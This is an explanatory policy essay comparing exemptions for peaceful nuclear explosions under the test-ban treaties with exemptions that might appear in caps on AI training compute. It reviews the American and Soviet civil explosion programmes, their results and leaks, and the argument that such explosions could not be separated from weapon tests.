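# Exemptions for peaceful nuclear explosions and for large AI training runs

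## Test bans, training caps and exemptions: the basic terms

A treaty may forbid an act because it can lead to harm, even though some parties want to do it for harmless purposes. The drafters can either ban the act outright and lose the harmless uses, or exempt those uses and risk allowing dangerous ones too.

This problem arose with nuclear explosions from the 1950s on. Weapon designers learn from test explosions, so governments that wanted to slow the arms race tried to stop testing. But a nuclear explosion can also move earth or shut off a runaway gas well, and the United States and the Soviet Union both ran programmes for such work between the late 1950s and 1988. A nuclear explosion whose declared purpose is civil is called a peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE), and in every negotiation over a test ban, governments had to settle whether PNEs would stay legal.

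Proposals to limit the computing power used to train AI models raise the same question of whether to allow exemptions. A ban on very large training runs would also stop one that produces only a medical model, unless the rule exempts it.

### Nuclear explosions and the five treaties

A nuclear explosive releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei, fusing light ones, or both. The amount of energy it releases is its yield, measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of the chemical explosive TNT, so the 150 kilotons that recurs in the treaties equals 150,000 tons of TNT, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which keeps an archive of arms-control documents. China's first bomb, in 1964, yielded 20 kilotons, and the largest nuclear explosion ever, a Soviet one in 1961, yielded 58 megatons (58,000 kilotons), according to the Arms Control Association's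 *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* (2025).

To fire a device underground, a crew places it in a drill hole or tunnel, runs cables to the surface, plugs the opening and detonates it from a distance. The United States first did this on 19 September 1957, in Nevada. If the device lies deep enough, the rock traps most of the radioactive debris. The explosion then pollutes less than one in the open air and reveals less to foreign governments, which have to judge it mainly from the shaking of the ground. Under the 1976 treaty, a 150-kiloton charge had to lie at least about 130 metres down.

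Five treaties make up the legal record:

- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions stayed legal if no radioactive debris crossed the border, as the text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* shows.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 barred its members without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive device, and promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions by another route. UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, from the United Nations disarmament office, gives the wording.
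- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons and left peaceful explosions to a later agreement. The text is in FAS's *Treaty ... on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974).
- The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNE Treaty), in NTI's *PNE Treaty* (1976), was that agreement. It allowed civil explosions away from the weapon test sites, under size limits and with a role for observers from the other side.
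- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, civil ones included.

The treaties of 1974 and 1976 did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, although both governments announced in 1976 that they would keep to the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime. The CTBT has still not entered into force. All 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first, according to the *Text of the Treaty* from the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares its enforcement. By April 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, but the United States, one of the 44, had not ratified it.

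### Training runs and training caps

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes the parameters. Software runs the model on a batch of examples, scores the output, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps batch by batch through all the training data.

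The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic steps in it, in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate this total. One works from the model's parameters. The other works from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the useful speed of each and the duration of the run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that appears in both European law and American proposals.

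Erben and colleagues give four reasons for regulating training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has tended to rise with what a model can do, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so rules based on it fall on the richest developers. But they call it an imperfect stand-in for capability, since better algorithms keep increasing what a model can do with the same number of operations.

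Unlike training, running a finished model to answer a user's question leaves its parameters unchanged, though it still takes a great deal of arithmetic. Engineers call this inference. The distinction between training and inference has become less clear. Erben and colleagues point to systems such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation to reason while they answer, and to models that learn from text other models have generated. In both cases, some of the gain in ability comes from computation that looks like inference, and a strict count of training operations could miss it.

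A training cap is a rule that forbids any training run above a stated number of FLOP. It would allow smaller runs, and by itself it would not stop anyone from using existing models or owning chips. Some rules use a FLOP threshold without capping training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows providers to train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it treats these models as potentially posing systemic risk and requires their providers to notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

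Training caps are so far only proposals. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House bill would pause the training of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The pause would work as a training cap while it lasted, but it would go further than a plain cap by also barring developers from modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, however slightly. The bill also contains a permanent ban based on what a system can do. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by its abilities and gives no FLOP figure.

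Neither version of the bill left committee, so as of early December 2026 American developers faced no cap. Sanders has said he will revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### What an exemption is

An exemption, or carve-out, is a rule that permits some acts that a ban or cap would otherwise forbid. The standard nuclear example is Article III of the 1974 treaty, which exempted explosions "for peaceful purposes" from the treaty's ceiling on underground explosions. An AI equivalent would be a clause in a training cap that let a hospital consortium exceed the limit to train a model for drug discovery.

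Three other legal devices can produce much the same result, and it is easy to confuse them with exemptions.

A threshold permits anything below a set size, whatever its purpose. Under the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, a 140-kiloton test was lawful even when everyone knew it was a weapon test. The 10²⁵ figure in the American bill would work the same way, since a developer below it would not have to explain what the model was for. An inspector enforcing a threshold has to measure yield or compute, but does not have to find out what anyone intends. The measurement can still be difficult, because yields are hard to determine from a distance and Erben and colleagues list several disputes over what belongs in a FLOP count.

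Under a licence, an authority approves each act before it takes place. Article V of the NPT provided that states without nuclear weapons could obtain the benefits of peaceful explosions through an international body and under international observation, at a price that excluded research and development costs. This is only roughly like licensing. Applicants would have gone through the international body, but the article does not set out a procedure for approving individual projects. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes a closer example, the Sanders–Casar bill, under which companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models.

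A definition settles which acts a ban covers, so an act outside the definition needs no permission. The CTBT forbids nuclear explosions but not every release of nuclear energy. In laser fusion, a laser makes a pellet a few millimetres across release nuclear energy inside a vessel that contains it. The United States stated in 1975, in connection with the NPT, that this was not a nuclear explosive device. FAS's *Article I*, an American commentary on the CTBT's opening article, concludes that the treaty does not prohibit such experiments, even though it has no clause exempting them. The commentary adds that American negotiators decided at the outset not to seek a technical definition of "nuclear explosion" in the text, because it was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

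The EU's AI Act similarly limits its scope by definition. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would presumably fall outside that definition, however much computation went into training it.

Whether a clause is called a definition or an exemption is partly a matter of drafting, and it matters less than what the clause allows a developer or a government to do. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, and then allow specific exclusions on clear criteria. Such an exclusion looks like a measurement rule, but if it removes enough operations from the count, a training run that would have exceeded the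 threshold falls below it, and the developer is as free as it would be under an explicit exemption.

### Exemptions by purpose, by actor and by place

A purpose-based exemption depends on what the act is for. Article III of the 1974 treaty is purpose-based on its face, and so is the drug-discovery clause imagined above. An actor-based exemption depends on who does the act, and a place-based exemption depends on where it is done.

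The NPT distinguishes by actor. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon "or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it first tested in October 1964, while India, which first tested in May 1974, does not. Applying this rule requires no inspections because it depends on a historical date, but it rewards the states that tested first and gives all others a lasting grievance. An AI training cap that exempted government laboratories, or a list of firms already training at the frontier, would also distinguish by actor.

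The protocol to the 1974 treaty (FAS, *Protocol to the Treaty*) required the two governments to exchange the coordinates of their weapon test sites. Every underground explosion inside those boundaries counted as a weapon test, whatever its stated purpose, so only an explosion outside them could qualify as peaceful. The classification therefore depended partly on location, which the other side could check with seismometers, and not only on motive.

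This rule made any explosion inside a test site a weapon test, but an explosion outside one was not peaceful merely because of its location. The PNE Treaty therefore had to return to purpose, and it forbade "any explosion which does not carry out a peaceful application". Its definition of an explosive didn't help distinguish peaceful uses, since it covered any device for producing an explosion, including both warheads and charges built for digging. A rule that allowed exempt training runs only in declared data centres would have the same problem. Inspectors would know where to look, but they would still have to determine whether a run there qualified for the exemption.

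### Loopholes and the two questions

A loophole is an exemption that lets a party obtain what the ban is meant to deny while formally complying. For example, a government might get weapons data without violating the wording of a test ban. Secretly firing a weapon above the treaty's limit is cheating, because it breaks the treaty rather than exploiting a flaw in its wording.

According to the commentary at FAS, the 1963 negotiators added the words "or any other nuclear explosion" because they recognised that any nuclear explosion could bring military benefits, and that a state could otherwise pass off militarily valuable explosions as purely civil. This reasoning raises two questions about any exemption, whether for explosions or for training runs. The first is whether outsiders can verify that an exempted act is what it is declared to be. The second is whether the act serves the prohibited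 purpose even when the declaration is true.

Suppose a training cap exempts medical research, and a company uses the exemption for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to design drugs. Inspectors would have to establish that the data and code in the data centre match the company's declaration, which may be hard. Even if they confirm that the declaration is accurate, the company's engineers will have learned how to carry out a run at a scale the cap otherwise forbids, and the finished parameters may be a useful starting point for another model. Better inspection would not prevent either outcome, since both can follow from a run that was honestly declared.

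## What peaceful nuclear explosions were used for and what they achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 150 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1961 and 1988. Whether an exemption for them was worth the trouble of policing depends on how useful they were. The record shows fairly clearly which uses worked as engineering, but less clearly which were worth the money, because most of the figures come from the organisations that ran the programmes.

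### The two programmes

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, set up Project Plowshare to look for civil uses of nuclear explosives. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, led the work, and by the end of 1958 its director, Edward Teller, had an ambitious list of projects. The Nevada National Security Site's *Bombs for Peace* (2023) mentions two harbours in Alaska, a canal across the Alaskan peninsula, a channel through a Pacific reef, oil from tar sands and shale, artificial aquifers, and mining by leaching, in which a liquid dissolves the metal out of broken ore.

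A moratorium on testing then delayed all nuclear shots for almost three years. The first Plowshare explosion, the 3-kiloton Gnome shot, took place on 10 December 1961 in a salt bed 361 metres underground near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The planners wanted to find out, among other things, whether they could recover the explosion's heat and collect isotopes from the salt. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the shot left a cavity about 50 metres across and 20 metres high. The AEC had invited observers from every country in the United Nations, and a cloud of radioactive gas escaped through a leak in the tunnel's plug. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) calls Gnome a technical success and a public relations disaster. No later Plowshare test pursued heat recovery.

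Milo Nordyke, who once directed a research centre at Livermore, is also the main source on the Soviet programme. He took most of his Soviet figures from Minatom, the Russian atomic energy ministry, and his own laboratory had pioneered this kind of work, but he is frank about failures.

The Soviet Union at first condemned peaceful nuclear explosions, and its chief delegate at a 1958 conference in Geneva called them a cover for continued bomb tests. In January 1965 it set off the first explosion of its own programme, Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy, which ran until September 1988. Nordyke counts 122 explosions with 128 charges, most of them between 2 and 20 kilotons.

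Other sources give different totals because they don't all count the same shots at the Semipalatinsk weapon test site in Kazakhstan. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* says the official list has 124 explosions, seven of them at Semipalatinsk. A seismologists' list, IRIS's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions in the Former Soviet Union, 1965–1988* (2001), has 117, the official total minus those seven. Nordyke includes five digging experiments at the test site but omits shots there that only developed explosives or ways of placing them, which probably explains why Nordyke's total is two lower than the official one.

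The table compares the programmes by use. The Soviet figures come from Nordyke, and the American figures are based on the purpose the Department of Energy gives for each test.

| Use | Soviet explosions | American tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic sounding of the Earth's crust and mantle | 39 | 0 |
| Storage cavities in salt, including three trial shots | 28 | 0 |
| Production of heavy elements | 13 | 3 |
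| Oil stimulation | 12 | 0 |
| Excavation | 10 | 6 |
| Gas stimulation | 9 | 3 |
| Sealing runaway gas wells | 5 | 0 |
| Other uses (for the United States, Gnome) | 6 | 1 |
| Developing explosives and studying their effects | not counted | 14 |
| Total | 122 | 27 |

More than half of the American tests did not try out any civil use. Minatom has published no purpose for seven of the 13 Soviet heavy-element shots, and Nordyke thinks some of them may have been weapon tests moved from Semipalatinsk.

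### Digging harbours, reservoirs and canals

Excavation looked like the best bargain because the price of a nuclear charge rises much more slowly than its energy. In 1964 the AEC told industry to expect to pay $350,000 for 10 kilotons and $600,000 for 2 megatons, which is 200 times the energy for less than twice the price. No chemical explosive could match that price on a big enough job.

On 6 July 1962 a crew in Nevada fired a 104-kiloton charge, Sedan, 194 metres down in loose desert sediment. It dug a crater 390 metres across and 98 metres deep, with a volume of 5.7 million cubic metres. To test a way of digging canals, the AEC fired five charges of about 1 kiloton each in March 1968, in a row and 46 metres apart. That test, Buggy, produced a trench 261 metres long, 77 metres wide and 20 metres deep. Livermore's designers also used nine tests to develop a cleaner explosive. According to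 Nordyke, their final design would put less fission debris into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion.

None of this led to a harbour or a canal. Project Chariot would have blasted a harbour at Cape Thompson, on Alaska's north-west coast, with one 200-kiloton charge and four of 20 kilotons. The AEC funded several years of ecological studies there but gave up the plan in 1962, which the U.S. Department of Energy attributes to environmental concerns and technical problems. Planners also proposed blasting a route through California's Bristol Mountains for a railway and a highway, but never carried out the plan. In early 1969 the American and Australian governments agreed to study digging a harbour with nuclear explosives at Cape Keraudren in Western Australia. They stopped that March because they found too little economic reason to continue.

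The largest American plan was a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. A presidential commission studied it from 1965 and reported in December 1970. The commission was confident that engineers would someday use nuclear explosions for massive earth-moving projects. It recommended developing the technology further, but advised the government not to base any current canal decision on the expectation that it would be ready. The 1963 test ban was another obstacle. During its ratification, Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, had told the Senate that nobody could dig such a canal through a small country without renegotiating the treaty, since debris would cross the border.

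The AEC phased out excavation in the early 1970s, when the canal study was over and public unease about fallout was rising. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* concludes that the programme did not show that large nuclear excavations were technically or economically feasible. That seems fair, because Sedan and Buggy showed that the size of a hole in Nevada could be roughly predicted from the size of the charge, but a canal would have required hundreds of charges in wet and varied ground near people.

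Soviet engineers built one usable structure with this method. On 15 January 1965, they fired a 140-kiloton charge 178 metres beneath the dry bed of the Chagan River, on the edge of the Semipalatinsk site, to create a reservoir in a region where rivers run for only part of the year. The explosion left a crater 408 metres across and 100 metres deep, with a raised lip that dammed the river. They then cut a channel through the lip, and the spring melt put 6.4 million cubic metres of water in the crater and another 10 million behind the lip. Both reservoirs still supplied water for cattle when Nordyke wrote in the 1990s.

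Chagan also sent about a fifth of its radioactive products into the air. American and Japanese monitors detected the debris over Japan, which made the test an apparent violation of the 1963 treaty. The United States took the explosion for a weapon test that had leaked by accident and asked for an explanation. The Soviet government replied that the leak was too small to have carried fallout beyond its territory, and after several more exchanges the two sides dropped the matter. Several days after the explosion, radiation at the crater's lip measured 20 to 30 roentgens an hour (the roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure). By the 1990s it had fallen to 0.0026 roentgens an hour, still more than a hundred times the local background. Soviet planners had spoken of needing more than 50 such reservoirs. They made one smaller crater later in 1965 and tried a different method three times in 1969 and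 1970, but they built none of the planned reservoirs.

Soviet planners had a bigger project in mind, a 112-kilometre canal to carry water from the north-flowing Pechora River towards the Volga and the shrinking Caspian Sea. Several hundred nuclear charges would dig the central 65 kilometres at an estimated third to half of the ordinary cost. In February 1971 Soviet scientists tested the idea with three 15-kiloton charges, code-named Taiga, in waterlogged sediment at the canal's southern end. The explosions left a trench about 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, but its sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. Although Taiga's charges produced as little as a tenth of the fission products of Chagan's, the United States and Sweden detected the debris and protested. Nordyke concludes that blasting was probably the wrong method for that stretch.

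Officials kept the canal in their plans until the mid-1980s. By then Soviet academics and officials had turned against large river diversions because of their possible effects on the environment and the climate. That objection would have applied equally to a canal dug with ordinary machinery, so the project's end is weak evidence about nuclear digging itself, and the Taiga trench is better evidence.

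### Getting more gas and oil out of the ground

A deeply buried explosion makes a cavity. In most rock the roof then falls in, leaving a tall chimney of rubble surrounded by cracks. In gas fields where the rock is too tight for gas to flow easily, the chimney and cracks give the gas a way to the well. Energy companies were interested in this from the start of Plowshare, and three joined the government in field tests.

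The first was Gasbuggy, conducted with El Paso Natural Gas on 10 December 1967. A 29-kiloton charge 1,292 metres beneath New Mexico made a chimney 102 metres high and 49 metres across. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*, gas production rose to six to eight times its previous rate, but the explosion had mixed the gas with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and ordinary processing could not be expected to make the gas acceptable to customers.

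The 40-kiloton Rulison test followed in Colorado on 10 September 1969, with the Austral Oil Company as partner. Opponents sued over the plan to burn off radioactive gas at the surface. In March 1970 a federal judge ruled that the burning posed no threat to public health, and the work continued. The last test, Rio Blanco, took place on 17 May 1973, also in Colorado. Engineers placed three 33-kiloton charges about 130 metres apart in a single hole and fired them together. Nordyke reports that all three tests produced significantly more gas than nearby conventional wells.

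The designers made real progress in reducing tritium. They built a special explosive for Rio Blanco that was less than 20 centimetres wide and produced under a fifth of a gram of it. Initial tritium levels fell from 0.7 microcuries per litre of gas at Gasbuggy to 0.175 at Rulison and 0.028 at Rio Blanco. Nordyke cites an estimate that cooking in an unventilated kitchen with gas at 0.01 microcuries per litre would give a dose of 1.3 millirem a year, less than one per cent of natural background. At that rate, undiluted early gas from Gasbuggy would have given about 90 millirem a year and gas from Rio Blanco less than 4. The promoters had good grounds for saying they had made the health risk small. But they hadn't persuaded people in Colorado or elsewhere to accept radioactive gas in their homes, and Nordyke doubts that anyone could have.

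The gas tests were also expensive, costing about $82 million by 1974. The U.S. Department of Energy cites an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of that, or roughly $12 million to $33 million. The $82 million paid for experiments, and later wells would not have had the same development costs, so the shortfall is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. But a commercial industry would have had to treat hundreds of wells over several decades. Meanwhile, companies were developing hydrofracturing, which cracks the rock with pressurized fluid and leaves no tritium behind.

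Under President Johnson, the government required an industrial partner to pay half the field costs of a Plowshare experiment, and after Gasbuggy it raised the share to 90 per cent. Nordyke thinks this significantly discouraged further interest. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* describes gas stimulation as technically feasible but of uncertain economic viability. The Department of Energy says Plowshare ended in June 1975, while Livermore and Nordyke say 1977.

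Soviet engineers also applied the method to oil, which Plowshare had never considered, according to *Review of the Soviet program on nuclear explosives for the national economy*, a Livermore paper of 1970. The first attempt, Butane, was in 1965 in a declining limestone field north of Orenburg. Three charges with a combined yield of about 12 kilotons raised production about 40 per cent above earlier projections. The three oil projects with published results had gains of about 40 to 80 per cent. The largest gas project, Neva, in eastern Siberia, did better than any project in the United States. A nearby exploratory well produced 3,000 to 5,000 cubic metres of gas a day before Neva's first 15-kiloton shot in 1976, and more than 100,000 a day afterwards in tests over 75 days. Soviet officials put the value of stimulating the field at 100 million roubles.

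Such valuations need caution, because they came from the people who wanted the projects. The Livermore paper notes that Soviet accounts of nuclear projects generally ended with a statement of their economic value. At least one oil field was also contaminated. At Grifon, near Perm, two 7.6-kiloton charges exploded in 1969 beneath an oil reservoir into which operators were pumping water to push out the oil. By 1978 radioactive caesium and strontium had begun to appear in wells near the explosions, and over the next ten years the contamination spread to about 65 wells, according to a Russian academician whom Nordyke cites. Minatom confirms that the region's refineries do not accept the oil.

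### Storage, burning wells and seismic lines

The cavity that a nuclear explosion makes in salt can stay open and store gas or liquid. Within minutes, the molten salt runs to the bottom and hardens, trapping most of the radioactive debris. Soviet gas fields at Orenburg and Astrakhan produced large amounts of condensate, a valuable mixture of light hydrocarbons that contained corrosive hydrogen sulphide. Storing it on the surface required expensive corrosion-resistant pressure tanks. At Orenburg, a 15-kiloton explosion more than a kilometre underground created a 50,000-cubic-metre storage cavity, which the gas industry began using in 1974.

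At Astrakhan the gas ministry ordered 15 explosions between 1980 and 1984. The cavities reportedly let the field and its processing plant start up well before conventional storage could have been ready. But six cavities stood empty and began to close under the pressure of the surrounding salt, some losing up to 40 per cent of their volume. Water got into five of them, and the operators abandoned all six. Water that leaks in dissolves the radioactive salt that hardened at the bottom, leaving the cavity with contaminated brine. Across the three full-scale storage projects, leaks ruined six cavities out of 23. Nordyke calls the application "somewhat successful", which is generous given that failure rate and the radioactive salt in the cavities.

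The Soviet use of nuclear explosions to put out gas-well fires is probably the best case for an exemption. On 1 December 1963 drillers lost control of a well in the Urtabulak field in Uzbekistan. It burned for almost three years and consumed more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough to supply a large city. Attempts to cap it at the surface pushed gas into neighbouring wells, and the hydrogen sulphide in the gas endangered the crews.

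In 1966 engineers drilled a slanting hole towards the runaway well. They aimed for a thick bed of clay about 1,500 metres down and estimated that the hole came within 35 metres of its target, give or take ten. They cooled the hole so that the explosive would survive the heat, lowered a 30-kiloton charge, plugged the hole and fired the charge on 30 September. The explosion squeezed the rock inwards and closed the well, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

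Soviet engineers repeated this at four other wells. It worked at three, though at Pamuk the gas took seven days to stop. The last attempt, near the mouth of the Pechora in 1981, failed, perhaps because nobody knew exactly where the runaway well lay. Minatom reports no radioactivity above background at the surface after any of the five explosions. Nordyke considers the technique valuable but adds that conventional methods then available in the United States might have closed the same wells. If so, the explosions made up for equipment and skills that the Soviet industry lacked.

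The most common Soviet use was seismic surveying of the Earth's deep structure. From 1971 the Ministry of Geology set off charges, most of them below 10 kilotons, along lines of 1,500 to 4,000 kilometres. A typical line had three or four charges, with hundreds of portable seismometers between them. Geologists could infer what the rock was like far below from how the seismic waves bent and slowed. Nuclear explosions gave profiles down to 200 to 300 kilometres, while chemical explosions had reached only 30 or 40 and were clearly inferior for surveys this deep and long. Minatom says that the data confirmed about 20 gas and condensate deposits in Siberia. Nordyke, who thinks well of the work, expects it to be most valuable for studying the Earth's structure.

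A few smaller trials also worked. At the two Kama sites, 10-kiloton charges about two kilometres down shattered the rock to create disposal zones for liquid industrial waste. Between 1976 and 1993, one site took more than 23 million cubic metres of waste from a soda factory, containing enough solids to quickly clog an ordinary disposal well. On the Kola Peninsula, two mining shots, Dnepr-1 and Dnepr-2, broke up more than a million tons of phosphate ore. As of 1994, the ore that miners had extracted still could not be taken to a refinery because there was no access road.

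Heavy-element production had the weakest results. The intense burst of neutrons from an explosion can build atoms heavier than uranium. American scientists made large quantities of some heavy elements this way but recovered only traces, and they failed to make element 114, their real target. Minatom has not said what, if anything, the Soviet experiments recovered.

### Leaks and what they left behind

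Of the 112 Soviet explosions meant to stay sealed underground, five released radioactivity promptly. The worst was Kraton-3, an explosion for seismic surveying in Siberia on 24 August 1978, about 120 kilometres from the village of Aikhal. Drilling or plugging the hole had melted some of the permafrost around it. The plug failed as the device exploded, and steam and radioactive gas escaped, drifting 150 kilometres over uninhabited forest and tundra.

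Surveyors there in 1990 measured 1,000 microroentgens an hour near the hole and up to 200 five kilometres away. The natural level at another explosion site in the region was 9 to 15, so radiation near the hole was still roughly a hundred times the natural level twelve years after the explosion. After a clean-up, levels outside a two-kilometre exclusion zone fell to between 30 and 50.

Nordyke reports that radiation returned to background levels beyond the industrial areas of all the sealed sites except Kraton-3 and one other. But radioactive gas escaped at 26 sites in all, mostly when crews reopened cavities or put them to use. The first Dnepr shot exposed the nearby city of Kirovsk to about a tenth of a year's natural radiation dose. People living near the explosions seldom knew of them at the time. When newspapers began to print lists of the sites in the late 1980s, the ministry had released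 too little data for anyone to judge the risk well. Russia still has more than 100 places where activity must be restricted and monitored indefinitely. The U.S. Department of Energy remains responsible for the radioactive material at the American sites.

### Did politics end the programmes too soon?

The promoters of peaceful nuclear explosions can reasonably complain that their programmes ended for reasons other than poor results. The American gas tests ended after three shots, just as the designers had cut tritium by a factor of 25. The public mood made Congress unlikely to approve any commercial venture, and the government had already moved nearly all the field costs on to industry. The Soviet programme stopped because President Gorbachev's 1989 moratorium on weapon tests also covered civil explosions, not because a review had found the programme uneconomic. Nordyke judges that the benefits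 of seismic sounding and oil stimulation appear to have exceeded their costs, with minimal risk to the public.

In 1991 Russian weapon scientists reportedly tried to revive peaceful nuclear explosions by founding a company, Chetek, to sell them, chiefly for destroying chemical weapons. Chetek proposed a demonstration on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya in 1992, but the Yeltsin government would not suspend the moratorium, and by the end of 1993 the company seems to have disappeared.

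The Soviet record nonetheless does not fit this argument well. Local protest could not stop a secret programme, the ministries that wanted explosions could get them, and the work went on for 23 years. A clearly worthwhile technology ought to have spread in those conditions. Only seismic sounding and storage did, and together they made up more than half of all the explosions. The oil projects reported good results, but the industry never adopted the method on a large scale. Waste disposal at Kama appeared successful, and Nordyke finds it "curious" that nobody repeated it elsewhere. Excavation stopped in 1974, fifteen years before the moratorium. There may have been good reasons for some of these decisions that Minatom never published, but it is hard to attribute them to public opinion.

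The two countries' experience also differed for reasons that had little to do with nuclear explosives. Neva's gas lay in limestone and dolomite, while the American tests were mostly in shale. The Soviet Union had vast empty regions and poorer conventional equipment, so an explosion there replaced a worse alternative. American companies would soon have hydrofracturing, and their customers could refuse the gas. Deep seismic sounding was the only use for which neither country had a good substitute at the time, but much of its return was scientific knowledge rather than income.

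James Schlesinger, who joined the AEC in 1971, pointed out that peaceful explosions could matter to a national economy only if a country used them widely, which meant many sites, each a possible source of radioactivity for the people nearby. This problem would have remained even with a friendlier public. A gas industry needed hundreds of wells, and the Pechora canal needed several hundred charges. An exemption only for occasional emergencies, such as a burning well, would therefore have protected very little of what the promoters hoped for. To protect the rest, an exemption would have had to make nuclear explosions a routine industrial activity.

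## Why a peaceful explosion could not be separated from a weapon test

Governments negotiating test bans had an objection to peaceful explosions that had nothing to do with cost or fallout, and it would have applied even to a cheap and perfectly clean one. American officials held that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapon test. This may sound like a complaint about seismometers, but it is mostly a claim about what the owner of a device gains by firing it. The argument has four steps:

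1. A charge built for civil work is a nuclear explosive, made with weapon technology.
2. Firing it gives its owner information or confidence that is useful for weapons.
3. Outsiders cannot examine the charge closely enough to rule this out without learning secrets.
4. So no rule can permit the explosion and deny the weapons benefit.

### The charge and the warhead

In a cable to its embassy in New Delhi, the State Department (1970) held that the technology of peaceful explosives was "indistinguishable" from that of nuclear weapons, and that developing any nuclear explosive was "tantamount" to developing a weapon because it could also destroy things. American officials still held this view six years later, after long talks with the Soviet Union. In a briefing paper for allies on the new PNE Treaty, included in the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission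 in Geneva*, they wrote that the treaty gave civil explosions the same 150-kiloton limit as weapon tests because it had not been possible to distinguish the two technologies. Abraham and Ramana, writing about India's programme, also see no inherent technical difference between setting off a peaceful explosive and setting off a weapon.

Warheads and civil nuclear explosives do have different design requirements, however. A warhead has to be light enough for a missile and has to work after years in storage, while a civil explosive is placed in a hole and fired on a date its owner chooses. Livermore built a slim, low-tritium explosive for the Rio Blanco gas test to meet needs that no army has. But a nuclear explosive that is too heavy and awkward for a missile can still destroy a city. Schmalberger (1991), in *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a guide from the United Nations disarmament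 research institute, notes that all five declared nuclear powers began with bombs for aircraft and made missile warheads later.

Schmalberger quotes Donald Westervelt, a writer on laboratory tests, as saying that a significant explosion might be distinguishable from a weapon test, but only if some attribute of the device "precluded any weapon application". Low tritium, low fallout and a narrow casing don't rule out weapon use, so the first premise holds.

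### What the owner learns

How much a state learns from a nuclear explosion depends on what it already knows. A state with a new fission design needs to know whether the ignition mechanism works and how large the yield is. A hydrogen bomb takes more work, because a fission explosion inside it, the primary, has to ignite the fusion fuel. Schmalberger writes that designers need several tests to get a primary that does this reliably, and many more to reduce its weight and size. By the 1970s the United States had carried out hundreds of explosions and would have learned little from one more of a familiar kind, while a state firing its first device would learn whether it could make a bomb.

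A treaty could therefore try to limit civil work to proven designs, such as a warhead type that its owner had already tested and put into service. This would remove much of the military benefit, but not all of it. Schmalberger points out that tests of an explosion's effects can double as reliability tests, because they use weapons from the stockpile. An explosion to create gas storage would also test reliability if it used a stockpiled warhead.

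Specialists disagreed about how much reliability tests were worth. Defenders of testing said that nuclear tests had revealed 75 per cent of the reliability problems in the American stockpile. At a news conference in 1986, three senators said that only 0.4 per cent of American explosions since 1945 had been designed to check reliability. Both figures could be true, since a test designed for another purpose can expose a defect by accident. If so, a peaceful explosion could also expose a defect.

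Some defenders of testing also feared that a ban would drive scientists out of the weapons laboratories. By that reasoning, a civil programme would help keep them there, even if it used only old designs.

Old fission designs would also have been unsuitable for excavation. When the Soviet Union officially described its first explosion, in 1949, as an exploration of peaceful applications, the United States responded that fission devices released too much radiation to have many such uses. American interest grew with the arrival of thermonuclear devices, which get much of their energy from fusion and can leave less radioactive debris. An excavation charge should get as little of its energy as possible from the fission primary, so its designers have to ignite fusion reliably with a small primary, as weapon designers do.

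The low-fallout charges needed their own development tests, and Livermore fired nine shots to develop its cleaner explosive. A rule that allowed only proven designs could have permitted an explosion to seal a burning gas well, where the debris stays deep underground. The rule would have worked for canals and harbours only if the designers had finished their development tests before the ban began. The 1976 treaty's agreed statement excluded development tests from the meaning of "peaceful application".

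Another possible safeguard was a ban on diagnostic instruments. In a weapon test, cables carry measurements from the device to recorders before the explosion destroys the equipment. Schmalberger writes that the release of neutrons, for example, reveals a good deal about how a device behaves. Without such measurements, designers would lack the detailed record they need to refine a weapon.

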